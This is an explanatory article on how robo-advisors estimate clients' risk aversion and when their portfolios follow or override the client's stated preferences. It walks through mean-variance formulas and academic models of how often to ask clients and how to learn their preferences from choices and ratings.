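# Robo-advisors and the choice between a client's risk preferences and better investment performance

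## What a robo-advisor does with a client's attitude to risk

A robo-advisor is software that recommends or manages an investment portfolio with little or no human involvement. It chooses the portfolio based on an estimate of how much risk the client will accept, which usually comes from the client's answers to a questionnaire. Suppose a client invests $100,000 through such a service, with $60,000 in stocks and the rest in bonds. Stocks then fall by 30%, the account drops to $82,000, and the client asks the software to sell the remaining stocks. The firm's market model predicts that staying invested will now earn more than selling. The software can sell the stocks, which would probably cost the client money, or keep the client invested in them despite the request.

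*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) describes a dilemma between catering to a client's risk preferences and resisting them for the sake of better returns. Human advisers face the same choice in each conversation with a client, but the firm behind a robo-advisor has to decide in advance on a rule that applies to every client.

### How the service works

The investment research company Morningstar assessed 16 American services for its *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* and found that most work the same way. A new client answers between a handful and more than a dozen questions about goals, time horizon, investing experience and likely reaction to losses. An algorithm converts the answers into a risk score, and each range of scores corresponds to a ready-made portfolio. The portfolios consist mostly of low-cost exchange-traded funds, which typically track a market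 index and trade like shares. A bold portfolio might hold 90% stocks and 10% bonds, and a cautious one 40% stocks and 60% bonds. Citi offers five levels of risk in each of its portfolio families, and Wealthfront offers 20 in total. The median annual fee is 0.25% of the account, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser.

After that the software rebalances, buying and selling to bring the mix back to its target, typically when a major asset class has drifted by about five percentage points. In the example above, if bonds held their price, the fall left the client with $42,000 of stocks in an account of $82,000, or 51%. To restore the 60% target, the software would buy another $7,200 of stocks. Routine rebalancing therefore buys stocks when a frightened client would want to sell them, even if nobody has decided to override the client's wishes.

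Robo-advisors differ in how much they do without asking the client. Some only recommend trades, and nothing changes until the client approves each one. Others trade on the client's behalf unless the client steps in, and Capponi and colleagues think "robo-manager" is a more accurate word for these. Clients with managed accounts can normally still set the level of risk, though some firms restrict this. Morningstar found that clients at E-Trade and Wells Fargo could move only one level up or down from the portfolio the questionnaire had produced, so a client who wanted to leave stocks altogether could not do it with that setting.

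The boundaries of the category are blurred. Fidelity's chatbot Freya answers questions about personal finance but makes clear that its answers are not advice, so it falls outside the definition (Fortune, 2026). Hybrid services, which combine software with human advisers, are at the other boundary and are now the norm. According to Morningstar, only one large American provider still offered no human advice. The brokerage Edward Jones introduced a hybrid service in 2026 that, according to *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* (Shaw, 2026), builds on the firm's network of branch advisers.

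Estimates of the industry's size vary because its boundaries are unclear. Morningstar put the US total at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, around 2% of the $36.8 trillion that American retail investors held. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) cites a figure of close to $2 trillion for 2025 from the data company Statista, without limiting it to one country. Individual firms' totals also include cash that never passes through a risk score. Wealthfront (2026) reported a record $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026. Of the $92.8 billion it reported for the quarter that ended in October 2025, $47.0 billion was in cash accounts and $45.8 billion in investment accounts.

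### From risk aversion to a share of stocks

Risk aversion is the amount of extra expected return that a person needs before accepting more risk. Formulas express it as a number, γ (gamma), which is higher for more cautious people. They usually measure risk as variance, the average squared distance of a return from its mean, and the square root of the variance is the volatility. In a fairly ordinary year, a stock market with an average return of 12% and a volatility of 20% will return between −8% and 32%.

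The mean-variance rule, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, combines these quantities. It selects the portfolio with the highest value of

expected return − (γ/2) × variance.

Capponi and colleagues cite an industry survey of more than 200 robo-advisors, a large majority of which used some form of this analysis. In the simplest case there is a single period and a choice between stocks and a safe asset. If a client puts a share w of the money into stocks, the expected return rises by w times the excess return, meaning the expected return on stocks minus the risk-free rate. The variance of the whole portfolio is w² times the variance of stocks. Each small addition to w therefore brings a constant gain in return and a growing penalty for risk, and the best share lies where the two are equal:

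stock share = (expected return − risk-free rate) / (γ × variance).

Suppose that stocks offer an excess return of 10%, which is generous, with a volatility of 20%. The variance is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. A client with γ = 4 should hold 0.10 / (4 × 0.04) = 62.5% in stocks, and a client with γ = 5 should hold 50%. On a $100,000 account, the second client has $12,500 less in stocks and an expected gain that is $1,250 a year lower. An error of one point in γ matters far more for risk-tolerant clients, because the stock share is inversely proportional to γ. The share falls by 21 percentage points between γ = 3 and γ = 4, but by less than three between γ = 9 and γ = 10.

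The $1,250 overstates the harm to the client, because holding less in stocks also reduces risk, which a cautious person values. The rule's own score is a fairer measure because it includes a penalty for risk. For someone whose γ really is 4, the best portfolio scores 3.125% above the risk-free rate, and the portfolio meant for γ = 5 scores 3%. The loss is an eighth of a percentage point, or $125 a year, which is half of a typical robo-advisor's fee. A loss that small is tolerable by the client's own standard, but it grows with the square of the error in the stock share. If the same client reports γ = 8 in a panic, the formula cuts the share to 31.25%, and the loss rises to about $780 a year.

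The firm's return forecast matters as much in the formula as the client's risk aversion, γ. Halving the forecast excess return from 10% to 5% reduces the stock share exactly as much as doubling γ. A firm that keeps a client invested because its model predicts a good return is also relying on an estimate, and expected stock returns are notoriously hard to estimate.

The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. Stocks in the example have a Sharpe ratio of 10/20, or 0.5. The client with 62.5% in stocks expects an excess return of 6.25% with a volatility of 12.5%, and the client with 50% expects 5% with a volatility of 10%, so both also have a ratio of 0.5. Within a single period, caution therefore lowers the expected return but does not change the Sharpe ratio. The ratio falls only when a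 client's caution changes over time in an unlucky pattern, for instance when risk aversion rises in recessions, just as stocks offer the most return for their risk. "Better investment performance" can therefore mean more money or a better ratio of return to risk, and an adviser that delivers one does not necessarily deliver the other.

### What the answers measure

A questionnaire can ask about a client's willingness to take risk, which is a matter of temperament, and about the client's financial capacity to bear it, which depends on wealth, income and when the client will need the money. A young surgeon with a secure salary may have great capacity but be distressed by a 5% loss. A retired gambler who needs the savings for next year's rent is willing to take risks but has little capacity to bear them. The γ in the formula stands for willingness, but advice that ignored capacity could ruin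 the gambler. Suitability law requires advice to fit both a client's circumstances and tolerance for risk.

Firms differ in how they weigh a client's attitude to risk against their capacity to take it. Morningstar found that Wealthfront asks about both, that Betterment relies mainly on capacity, and that E-Trade's short questionnaire left capacity out. Lambrecht and colleagues cite research on a robo-advisor that based its recommendations mostly on goals and time horizon and gave little weight to the client's attitude to risk. The same person could therefore give the same answers to different firms and receive noticeably different portfolios. Outsiders can seldom tell why, because firms usually keep the details of their algorithms private.

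Willingness is also harder to measure than capacity. In *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, Ross (2019) summarised a spring 2016 study of 13 robo-advisors in Germany, Britain and the United States. The researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's answers to questions on the same subject rise and fall together. Most of the questionnaires fell short of the accepted threshold, and some services asked questions that did not affect the risk assessment. The study is ten years old and its sample is small. Alpha also tends to be low when a questionnaire is brief or covers several subjects, so the poor results may partly come from mixing willingness with capacity in a few questions. Still, a score based on so few answers can easily be off by one point of γ, the difference that moved $12,500 above.

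Research on risk attitudes in general draws on much more data. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of risk preference. The measures included people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they did risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choices between gambles. The self-reports were more stable over time than the tasks, which supports the use of questionnaires and counts against the common assumption among economists that choices reveal more than words. But Bagaïni and colleagues also found low agreement between different measures. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* sets out a common standard, which is a correlation of at least 0.5 between two measures of the same trait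 and about 0.8 between two sittings of the same test a week or two apart. Where two measures agree poorly, a client's risk score depends heavily on which one the firm chose, even if the client's answers are steady.

A person's attitude to risk can be steady over years and still change a good deal from day to day. For *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022), researchers asked 2,266 people about risk daily during 2020. Measured risk aversion changed from day to day, and it moved with the daily change in the number of people in hospital with COVID-19. Random error in the answers would not follow the hospital figures, so at least some of the movement was a response to news.

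Much of the theory of robo-advice depends on whether such a response is a mistake. Models in this field distinguish a client's stated preference, which is the level of risk they report, from their actual preference, which is their attitude without the passing influence of recent market moves. The gap between the two is the behavioural bias. In Capponi and colleagues' account, clients exaggerate their risk aversion after the market does badly and understate it after a good run. But nobody observes the actual preference. The client in the opening example would give the same answers whether they were panicking or had a sensible reason for caution, such as working in an industry that sheds jobs whenever stocks fall.

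### When the portfolio departs from the client's report

An adviser overrides a client when it invests differently from what the client's stated preference implies. An override is easiest to defend when it corrects a false report. If a client whose actual risk aversion (γ) is 4 reports 5 after a bad month, an adviser that keeps using 4 serves the client's attitude to risk better than the client's answer would. This defence depends on the accuracy of the adviser's estimate. If the client's γ really has risen to 5, continuing to use 4 forces more risk on the client than they want, even though they reported their preference correctly.

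A client's report of their attitude to risk can also be accurate and still lead to lower returns. Some people truly want fewer stocks in a recession, and they will probably earn less over a whole business cycle as a result. The advisor has no error to correct in this case, so overriding the client needs another justification, such as that the client will later be glad of the money or hired the advisor for protection from exactly this impulse. Better measurement would not settle the matter, because the firm and the client disagree about how much a higher return is worth, and the client has to live through the losses involved in pursuing it.

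Sometimes the firm gains by departing from a client's risk preferences. Morningstar found that Ally Invest, the investment arm of an online bank, placed clients by default in "Cash-Enhanced" portfolios. These had no advisory fee but kept 30% of the money in cash, at an interest rate slightly below the federal funds rate, the benchmark for overnight loans between American banks. The alternative held 2% in cash and cost 0.30% a year. Holding 30% in cash lowers the expected return whatever the client's risk aversion, γ. In March 2026 ThinkAdvisor reported that Ally Invest would pay $500,000 over conflicts of interest. According to the report, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment advisers, had found that the firm breached its fiduciary duty to act in clients' best interest in connection with these accounts.

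## How often an adviser should ask: the model of Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou

An adviser that asks a client about risk every month will often get answers that reflect the latest market news, while one that asks every five years may be investing for someone whose job, income and family have changed. Capponi and colleagues first circulated a mathematical model of this trade-off in 2019 and published the final version in *Management Science* in 2022. They use the same model to argue for keeping clients in stocks through a recession. How often to ask has to be settled first, because a firm that has misjudged a client's preferences cannot tell whether it is following or overriding them.

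### Actual and reported risk aversion

Capponi and colleagues write the client's actual risk aversion as a product:

actual γ = age factor × personal factor × economy factor.

The age factor rises steadily towards the end of the investment period, consistent with evidence that people become more cautious with age. If it grows by 2% a year, a client with a γ of 4 twenty years before retirement will have a γ of about 6 at retirement. The economy factor has one value while the economy grows and a higher one in a recession, when studies find that investors are more averse to risk.

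The personal factor covers changes in income, education, financial knowledge and anything else that alters this particular client's caution. It stays the same in most months, but with probability p a shock multiplies it by a random amount that averages one, so nobody can predict the direction. In their numerical examples, Capponi and colleagues set p at 5% a month and the spread of the shocks, σε, at 0.64 on a logarithmic scale. Such a client has a shock every 20 months on average. A shock one standard deviation above the mean raises γ from 4 to about 6.2, and one standard deviation below lowers it to 1.7.

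The client does not report this number accurately. In the model,

reported γ = actual γ × exp(−β × average market surprise since the last contact).

The market surprise is a month's stock return minus the expected return, and β measures how strongly the client reacts to it. Suppose that β is 4 and that returns since the last contact have averaged three percentage points a month below expectation. The multiplier is then exp(0.12), or about 1.13, so a client whose actual γ is 4 reports about 4.5. With the figures used earlier (an excess return of 10% and a volatility of 20%), the share of stocks under the one-period mean-variance rule falls from 62.5% to 55%.

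After a run of returns three points a month above expectation, the same client understates γ by 11%. Capponi and colleagues treat the difference between 13% and 11% as a form of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Under the one-period rule, however, the good run changes the portfolio slightly more, adding eight points of stocks, while the bad run removes seven. Over several periods, they find that bad returns affect the portfolio more than good ones do.

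The formula uses the average surprise since the last contact, and over a longer period good and bad months partly cancel out. With an annual volatility of 20%, the standard deviation is 5.8 percentage points for a single month's surprise, 2.9 for the average over four months and 1.7 for the average over a year. A client who answers once a year therefore gives a less biased answer than one who answers every month.

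### What the adviser sees and how it invests

The adviser observes market returns, the state of the economy and every γ the client has reported. It cannot see a personal shock until the client next reports. Between contacts, it adjusts the last reported γ for age and the economy. If the client in the example reports 4.5 and a recession then multiplies risk aversion by 1.25, the adviser raises its estimate to 5.6 without asking, but the client's actual γ is now 5. Because the adviser treated the report as accurate, the 13% error stays in its estimate until the next contact, and any personal shock in the meantime adds to it.

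The adviser uses this estimate to choose the share of stocks at each date by the mean-variance rule, applied to the return over all the time left until the end date. Over many periods, this rule can lead to a plan that the client will later want to drop, which economists call time-inconsistent. Suppose that a client has $100,000, with 60% in stocks, and that stocks will return either 30% or −10% this year with equal odds. The account will then stand at $118,000 or $94,000, and today the gap between those amounts is part of the risk. The client can narrow the range of final outcomes by planning to hold fewer stocks after a good year and more after a bad one. But a year later, a client with $94,000 has no reason to care about the $118,000 that did not happen, and would rather hold the usual share of stocks than follow the plan. The problem arises even if γ never changes, and a changing γ gives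 the client another reason to drop the plan.

In a 2020 talk on the model, Capponi and colleagues listed three ways to deal with this inconsistency. The adviser can ignore it and make a new plan at every date, fix a plan at the start and hold the client to it, or look for a plan that the client will never want to change. They took the third approach and treat the client at each date as a separate player in a game. The player at the last date faces an ordinary one-period problem. The player one period earlier knows what the last one will do and chooses the best stock share given that choice, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

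In this solution the adviser usually holds less in stocks if it expects losses to frighten the client. Suppose the client in the example will report a lower γ after a good year and hold 70% in stocks, or a higher γ after a bad year and hold 50%. If stocks are expected to return 10% in the second year and the safe asset nothing, the $118,000 should grow to about $126,300 and the $94,000 to $98,700, a gap of $27,600. With 60% in stocks either way, the gap would be $25,400. Because the client's reactions widen the range of outcomes, the adviser takes less risk at the start, an adjustment that Capponi and colleagues call a hedging demand.

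In the specific model with the formulas above, market returns affect later values of γ only through the bias. The extra caution therefore comes from the bias, which harms the client even before any market fall. The adviser invests less in stocks today because it expects to follow what the client reports later when frightened.

### The best interval between contacts

To compare schedules, Capponi and colleagues measure how far the adviser's estimate is from the client's actual preference. They take the client's risk tolerance, which is 1/γ, and calculate

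average over all months of |estimated tolerance − actual tolerance| / actual tolerance.

They call this a measure of personalisation, and a lower value means a better fit. The stock share is roughly proportional to risk tolerance, so a value of 0.12 means the share is typically off by about 12% of its correct size. For a client who should hold 62.5% in stocks, that is an error of about 7.5 percentage points.

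The exact measure is awkward to work with, so they derive an approximation. Write φ for the number of months between contacts and σ for the monthly volatility of stocks. The typical size of the bias is b = βσ/√φ, which shrinks as the interval grows. The typical chance that the client has had a personal shock the adviser has not heard about is q = p(φ − 1)/2, which grows with the interval. Then

average error ≈ 0.80 × [(1 − q) × b + q × √(b² + σε²)].

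The factor 0.80 is the square root of 2/π, which converts the standard deviation of a bell curve into its average absolute deviation. The term with (1 − q) covers cases where only the bias is wrong, and the term with q covers cases where the adviser has also missed a personal shock. Capponi and colleagues prove that this expression has a single lowest point, so one interval is best.

The values below come from the formula, with β = 4, p = 0.05, σε = 0.64 and a monthly volatility of 0.20/√12, or 5.8%.

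| Months between contacts | Error from the bias alone | Error when a personal shock is also missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.000 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.013 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.039 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 0.039 | 0.141 | 0.180 |

The approximate formula gives the lowest error, about 0.12, for contact every four months, and about 0.18 for both monthly and yearly contact. Capponi and colleagues plot the formula beside the exact measure for the same market and the same personal shocks, at several values of β, and report that the two are close. For this client, in an economy that stays in one state, calculating the exact measure directly gives 0.19 for monthly contact, 0.12 for every four months and 0.17 for yearly contact. The formula therefore slightly overstates the error for yearly contact.

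The best interval depends on the client and the market. A client who reacts half as strongly to returns (β = 2) should hear from the adviser every two or three months. If market volatility doubles, the interval lengthens from four months to about seven, because larger surprises take longer to cancel out. More frequent personal shocks shorten the interval, but monthly contact becomes best for the client in the table only if p rises from 5% to about 27%, or one large personal change every four months.

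If the client has no bias, the adviser should ask at every opportunity, since the model has no penalty for contact and each answer is accurate. If the client's personal circumstances never change, the adviser should never ask again after the first contact. This second result depends on a convenient assumption about the first report. The formula averages the surprises over a period as long as the planned interval, including months before the client joined, so with an endless interval the first report contains no bias. A real client who signs up just after a crash would give a biased first answer, and a firm that never asked again would keep relying on it.

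Capponi and colleagues consider their estimate of the best interval conservative, meaning that the true one is probably longer. The best interval is longer when they compare whole portfolios instead of values of γ, because expected future bias also affects today's investments. It is longer still if clients choose when to get in touch, since they are most likely to do so after extreme returns.

The best interval may also be shorter than the model suggests. The measure counts a 40% error as twice as bad as a 20% error, but under the mean-variance rule it is four times as bad, because losses grow with the square of the error. Squaring gives more weight to the rare large errors caused by missed personal shocks, relative to the frequent small ones caused by the bias. For a client with $100,000 and a γ of 4, the one-period rule gives an expected loss of roughly $180 a year with monthly contact,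 $130 with contact every two months, $165 every four months and almost $500 with yearly contact. By this standard, two months is best, and asking too rarely does much more harm than asking too often.

### How far to trust the interval

The result depends on the client averaging the surprises since the last contact. Capponi and colleagues relate this to myopic loss aversion, which the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler introduced in 1995. People who feel losses more strongly than gains and judge an investment over short periods see many losses and become reluctant to hold stocks. With an average return of 10% and a volatility of 20%, stocks lose money in about 44% of months but only 31% of years. In their talk, Capponi and colleagues also cite a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, which found that how often people evaluate their returns affects how much risk they will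 accept.

The interval in the model is how often the adviser asks about risk, though, and myopic loss aversion concerns how often clients look at their returns, which they can do in an app on any day. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) describes platforms that use push notifications and achievement badges to keep clients engaged, and warns that these may encourage impulsive behaviour. A firm that asks about risk only once a year may therefore not get calmer answers if it also sends clients market alerts every morning.

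If the client reacts only to last month's returns, regardless of when the adviser last asked, then waiting does not reduce the bias and the firm should ask every month. If the client reacts to the total shortfall since the last contact, waiting makes the bias worse. The averaging formula implies that a year in which stocks return 12 points less than expected raises the reported γ by only 4%, which seems low for a client who has just seen that shortfall. Capponi and colleagues chose the formula and the value of β for illustration and did not estimate them from clients' answers.

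Their talk also assumes that the firm knows β from the start. But a firm that knows β can do better than wait. It can see the market surprise, so it can calculate how much the client has exaggerated and subtract that from the report. In the example, the firm would correct the report of 4.5 after the bad run back to 4, and it could then ask as often as it likes. Even a poor estimate of β would help. If the true β is 4 and the firm uses 2, correcting every monthly report leaves an average error of about 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the best schedule without correction.

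In the model, the adviser leaves the bias in its estimate. Capponi and colleagues offer an interpretation that would explain this, in which the adviser proposes a portfolio that suits the client's actual γ and the client overrules it in response to recent returns. The firm then cannot remove the bias, because the client makes the final decision. The mathematics is the same, but a longer interval now gives the client fewer chances to overrule the firm, which is harder to defend as better measurement. Capponi and colleagues cite Wealthfront's limit on changes to a client's risk score in support of their result, but that limit can work either by improving measurement or by giving the client fewer chances to overrule the firm.

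Capponi and colleagues mention, as an idea for later work, restricting contact in bad economic conditions to keep clients invested in stocks. A contact schedule with that purpose no longer aims to match the client's actual risk preference. In their model, a recession raises clients' actual risk aversion, so at least part of the increase a client would report is real.

Capponi and colleagues leave out ordinary mistakes in clients' answers but expect that such mistakes would favour even less contact. This follows only if the adviser discards old answers. An adviser that took a suitable average of the last four monthly reports would cancel the same market surprises as one that asked every four months, but it would start to respond to a job loss within a month. *PreFER* (2026) treats repeated questions as a way to reduce error. The client comments on a proposed portfolio, and the software infers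 a value of γ that equals the true value plus an error. It then updates its estimate until the client accepts a portfolio or a stopping rule applies.

This analysis assumes that an actual γ exists. Much of the later research makes a similar assumption. For example, *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) assumes that each client has a true utility function, a formula for how much they value each amount of money, which the adviser cannot observe. However, *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) notes that people sometimes give contradictory answers about risk in questionnaires, which makes it hard to find any utility function that matches them. For such clients, the average error in the table has no clear meaning. A firm that asked them less often would see fewer contradictions but would not know them any better.

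### When a market fall changes the client's position

The model counts every reaction to market returns as bias. Capponi and colleagues justify this by saying that past returns do not help predict future ones once the state of the economy is known. That is a good reason for a client not to expect lower returns after a fall, but it does not show that the client can still bear the same risk.

Suppose a client has $100,000, with $60,000 of it in stocks, and will need $60,000 next year for a house. Stocks fall by 30% and the account drops to $82,000, so the money the client can afford to lose shrinks from $40,000 to $22,000. If the client is comfortable holding stocks worth one and a half times that cushion, the right amount of stocks falls from $60,000 to $33,000, or 40% of the account. In the one-period formula this is equivalent to γ rising from 4.2 to 6.2, even though the client has not panicked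 or changed the plan for the house.

The model cannot represent this increase because it assumes that personal shocks are unrelated to market returns and that γ does not depend on wealth. Capponi and colleagues cite several studies that support the second assumption, but they acknowledge others that find people take proportionally less risk as they become poorer. Unless a recession begins at the same time, the adviser would treat the client's higher γ as a passing reaction to bad returns. If it rebalanced to 60% and waited for the next scheduled contact, it would hold $49,200 in stocks for someone who can afford to hold only $33,000. This client needs the adviser to ask immediately after the fall, when the answer would be least reliable according to the model.

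Data on investors' behaviour would not easily separate the two cases. Capponi and colleagues suggest estimating the bias from the records of people who manage their own investments and resemble the client. The firm would convert the share of their portfolios held in stocks into values of γ, remove the effects of age and the economy, and attribute any remaining changes that follow market moves to bias. An investor who sold in a panic, one who sold to protect a house deposit and one who sold because they had come to expect lower returns would all look the same in these records. The 2020 talk lists separating risk aversion from expectations as a problem for future work.

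### An interval without bias

Liang, Strub and Wang (2023), in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, approached the question with a model in which clients always report their preferences correctly. They start from a weakness in the usual theory, which requires a client to decide now how they will value money on a fixed future date. A forward performance process begins with the client's present utility function and derives the next one from it. Under the new function, the best available strategy must keep expected utility at its present level, and no other strategy can raise it. The firm repeats this step at each evaluation date.

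This removes the need for a game between present and future selves, because the client never has a reason to abandon the strategy. Liang and colleagues point out that with the mean-variance rule, a robo-advisor could just as plausibly hold the client to the original plan, and that their approach avoids having to choose. Their approach also needs no end date. If a client reaches the planned date and forgets to withdraw the money, the firm can continue investing it consistently with the client's earlier preferences. The strategy ignores forecasts of later market conditions, even if the firm has them.

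In Liang and colleagues' application to robo-advisors, the firm trades in every period but learns the client's current preferences only at scheduled contacts. It also updates its view of the market only then, because the client has to approve that view. Between contacts, both the client's risk tolerance and the chance of a rise in the market may drift, within limits that widen over time. Liang and colleagues compare the amount the firm holds in stocks with the amount it would hold with current information. They schedule the next contact for when the largest possible gap between the two would exceed what the client will tolerate, which is 30% of the client's wealth in their numerical example. This rule protects the client against the worst case, whereas Capponi and colleagues minimise the average error.

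Without bias, only uncertainty determines how often the adviser should ask, and greater uncertainty about either the client or the market means asking more often. In the numerical example, the interval is more sensitive to uncertainty about the market than to uncertainty about the client's risk preferences. Liang and colleagues also study a human expert who updates the market forecasts of an automated trading system, and in that case they include a cost for each update. With a cost of 0.2%, updating every three periods gives the best result of the intervals they tried. Accounting for a client's time and attention in a similar way would be a reason to ask less often, even if every answer were accurate.

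In both models, the firm should contact the client less often when markets are more volatile, but for different reasons. In Capponi and colleagues' model, volatility makes the client's answers more biased. In Liang and colleagues' model, volatility leads the firm to hold less in stocks, so an outdated estimate of the client's preferences causes a smaller error in the portfolio. This second result holds only if everything else stays the same, including the firm's uncertainty about those preferences. If volatile markets also put clients' jobs or plans at risk, that uncertainty increases, and the firm may need to ask sooner under the same model.

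## Learning risk aversion from clients' choices and ratings

Few people could put a number on their own risk aversion, γ, and an answer given just after a market fall may partly reflect the fall. An adviser can instead estimate γ from the portfolios a client picks, or from the client's ratings of portfolios it proposes. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, assuming that they usually act in line with those goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and searches for the behaviour that best achieves it.

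### Deciding when to let the client choose

In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) modelled an adviser that observes the state of the market but not its client's γ. Each month it either invests on its own or lets the client pick the portfolio. The adviser learns from the client's choice, but choosing takes the client's time and the client may choose badly. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploration (acting in order to learn) and exploitation (using what one already knows).

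The client's γ may differ from one market state to another, so the adviser estimates it separately for each. Within a state, the client's choices scatter around the actual γ, and the model assumes that the errors average out to zero. The adviser therefore corrects erratic choices but never a consistent reaction to the market, which counts as part of the client's actual preference. The algorithm has four steps:

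1. Before it starts, the firm sets a number C, which is how many times the client will choose in each market state.
2. Each month, the adviser identifies the current state and checks how often the client has already chosen in it.
3. If the client has chosen fewer than C times, the client picks a portfolio and the adviser invests accordingly. The adviser then works out the γ for which that portfolio would be best and includes it in a running average for that state.
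4. Once the client has chosen C times, the adviser invests by the average, rounded to the nearest value on its list of candidates. It does not ask again in that state.

If three choices in one state imply a γ of 8, 14 and 11, the estimate goes from 8 to 11 and stays there. A higher C lowers the client's results early on and improves them later. Because the adviser does all its exploration in a state first, it would never detect a change in the client's circumstances after the last question.

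Alsabah and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated clients, averaging the results of 10,000 ten-year runs. Their market has three states, with expected monthly stock returns of 0.5%, 0.875% and 1.25% and monthly volatilities of 3%, 4% and 5%. Each month, it has a 92% chance of staying in the same state. Their formula for γ leaves out the factor of one half in the mean-variance rule given earlier. After conversion to that rule, their clients' γ ranges from 4.4 to 16.6, and a single choice can imply a γ up to 6 above or below the client's true value. In the middle state, a client with a γ of 10.4 should hold 41% in stocks but may pick anything from 26% to 96%. Each choice takes an hour, which they value at $29.51, or 0.08% of an average account of $37,500.

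With C set to 5, the adviser came close within about two years to the results of one that knew the client's γ from the start. It did so without learning γ precisely, since the average of five such choices is typically off by about 1.6. But losses grow with the square of the error, so for the client with a γ of 10.4, this error costs only a little over $1 a month in the middle state, compared with about $11 for following a single noisy choice.

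Alsabah and colleagues also prove a general guarantee that, with high probability, the adviser invests almost as well as possible in all but a limited number of months. That number grows moderately with the planning horizon and the accuracy required. The guarantee applies only if C is large enough for the adviser to find the exact candidate. For the simulated clients, one of their formulas gives about 25,000 choices per state for 95% confidence, or more than 2,000 years of monthly choices. They acknowledge that such limits are very conservative, but the two-year result is supported only by simulation.

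They compared the adviser with an investor who acts alone and spends an hour every month choosing a portfolio. The adviser did better even when its client made large mistakes and the lone investor made none. Most of this advantage comes from saving time. For the client with a γ of 10.4, holding stocks is worth about $50 a month on average after the penalty for risk, and the lone investor loses $30 of that to the time spent deciding. A real investor could avoid most of this cost by reviewing the portfolio once a year. A fairer comparison sets the cost of time to zero and lets both the client and the lone investor make mistakes. The adviser still did better over five years, because averaging several choices removes much of the error in each.

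This advantage depends on errors that cancel out. Averaging cannot remove a consistent error, so the firm would have to learn its size in some other way, although Alsabah and colleagues write that their analysis extends easily to clients who consistently overstate or understate their caution. They also point out that the algorithm gives little weight to the cost of learning, which may suit someone saving for retirement but not someone who will need the money soon.

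### Rating one proposal at a time

In *PreFER*, Yuwei Wang and Hoi Ying Wong have the client rate a proposal instead of choosing a portfolio. The adviser can describe the proposal as a set of possible gains and losses with their probabilities. The client rates it before knowing how the investment turns out, and also indicates whether the proposal is too cautious or too bold.

To get from a rating to γ, the model treats the score as the probability that the client would accept the proposal. It assumes that each client has a best amount to hold in stocks and is also willing, to a lesser degree, to hold amounts close to it. Plotted against the amount in stocks, this willingness forms a curve that peaks at the best amount. A lower γ moves the peak towards larger amounts. The adviser draws the same kind of curve for its own guess at γ and proposes the amount at the peak. Then

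score = client's curve / (c × adviser's curve),

where both curves take their values at the proposed amount. The number c is the highest ratio of the client's curve to the adviser's anywhere in the range, which keeps the score from exceeding 100%.

The formula comes from rejection sampling, a method John von Neumann described in 1951 for drawing random numbers from a complicated distribution. A computer draws a number from a simpler distribution and accepts it with the probability given by the formula. The programmer knows the curves of both distributions and calculates that probability, whereas the adviser knows its own curve and the score, and solves for the client's curve.

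It can do this because the client's curve has only one unknown, γ. Wang and Wong prove that the score is 100% when the guess is right and falls steadily as the actual γ moves away from the guess in either direction. So a score below 100% fits at most one γ above the guess and one below it, and the adviser can tell which one is right from the response "too bold" or "too cautious".

For example, suppose, as Wang and Wong do in their examples, that stocks will either rise by 15%, with a probability of 70%, or fall by 10%, and that the client's γ is between 3 and 7. With money in units of $10,000, the best amount to hold in stocks is about $50,110 divided by γ. This γ belongs to a different utility function, so its values can't be compared with those in the mean-variance rule. The adviser guesses that γ is 5 and proposes $10,020 in stocks, which gives a 70% chance of gaining about $1,500 and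 a 30% chance of losing about $1,000. The client scores this proposal at 87%. If the client finds it too bold, γ is 7 and the next proposal is $7,160. If the client finds it too cautious, γ is about 4.6 and the next proposal is about $10,900.

The same score thus implies a change of two points in one direction and less than half a point in the other. For clients more cautious than the guess, a small difference in the score changes the estimate a lot. A client with a γ of 6 would give the first proposal a score of 93%, so answering 87% by mistake would raise the estimate by a whole point. The calculation also depends on a setting for how indecisive the client is, which most clients would find as hard to state as γ.

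If clients could rate proposals perfectly, one round would be enough. For imperfect ratings, Wang and Wong assume that the errors in the implied values of γ average zero. An adviser that uses only the latest score will need 1/p rounds on average, where p is the chance that a single noisy score leads to a proposal the client accepts. If the adviser averages all the implied values instead, the chance that the client accepts the Nth proposal is at least

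1 − [variance of the error / (N − 1)] × (1/a² + 1/b²),

where a and b are how far the estimate can fall below or rise above the actual γ before the client rejects the proposal. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the estimate can be off by 0.5 either way, the client will accept the 21st proposal with a probability of at least 90%. This is a minimum for any pattern of errors. If they follow a bell curve, the chance is already about 95% at the fifth proposal.

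Simulations show the benefit of averaging. In one, random shocks disturbed some of the simulated client's answers. With the latest-score method, the client's score reached 99% in the fourth round, fell to 43% in the fifth and was 67% in the ninth. With averaging, it rose fairly steadily to 99.7% in the ninth.

When a client accepts a proposal, the adviser still doesn't know γ exactly. In the example, a client who scores the first proposal at 92% or more could have a γ between about 4.8 and 6.2. PreFER builds on the forward approach of Liang and colleagues to carry this range into later periods. If the market outlook changes and the client does not get in touch, the adviser looks for a portfolio that would score well for every γ in the range. This becomes harder as the outlook for stocks improves, because the same error in γ then misallocates more money.

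These results come from proofs and simulations. Wang and Wong did not test whether real clients' ratings behave like acceptance probabilities. A client who rates every proposal harshly would push each estimate too far from the proposal, in whichever direction the client indicates, and these errors might not cancel out.

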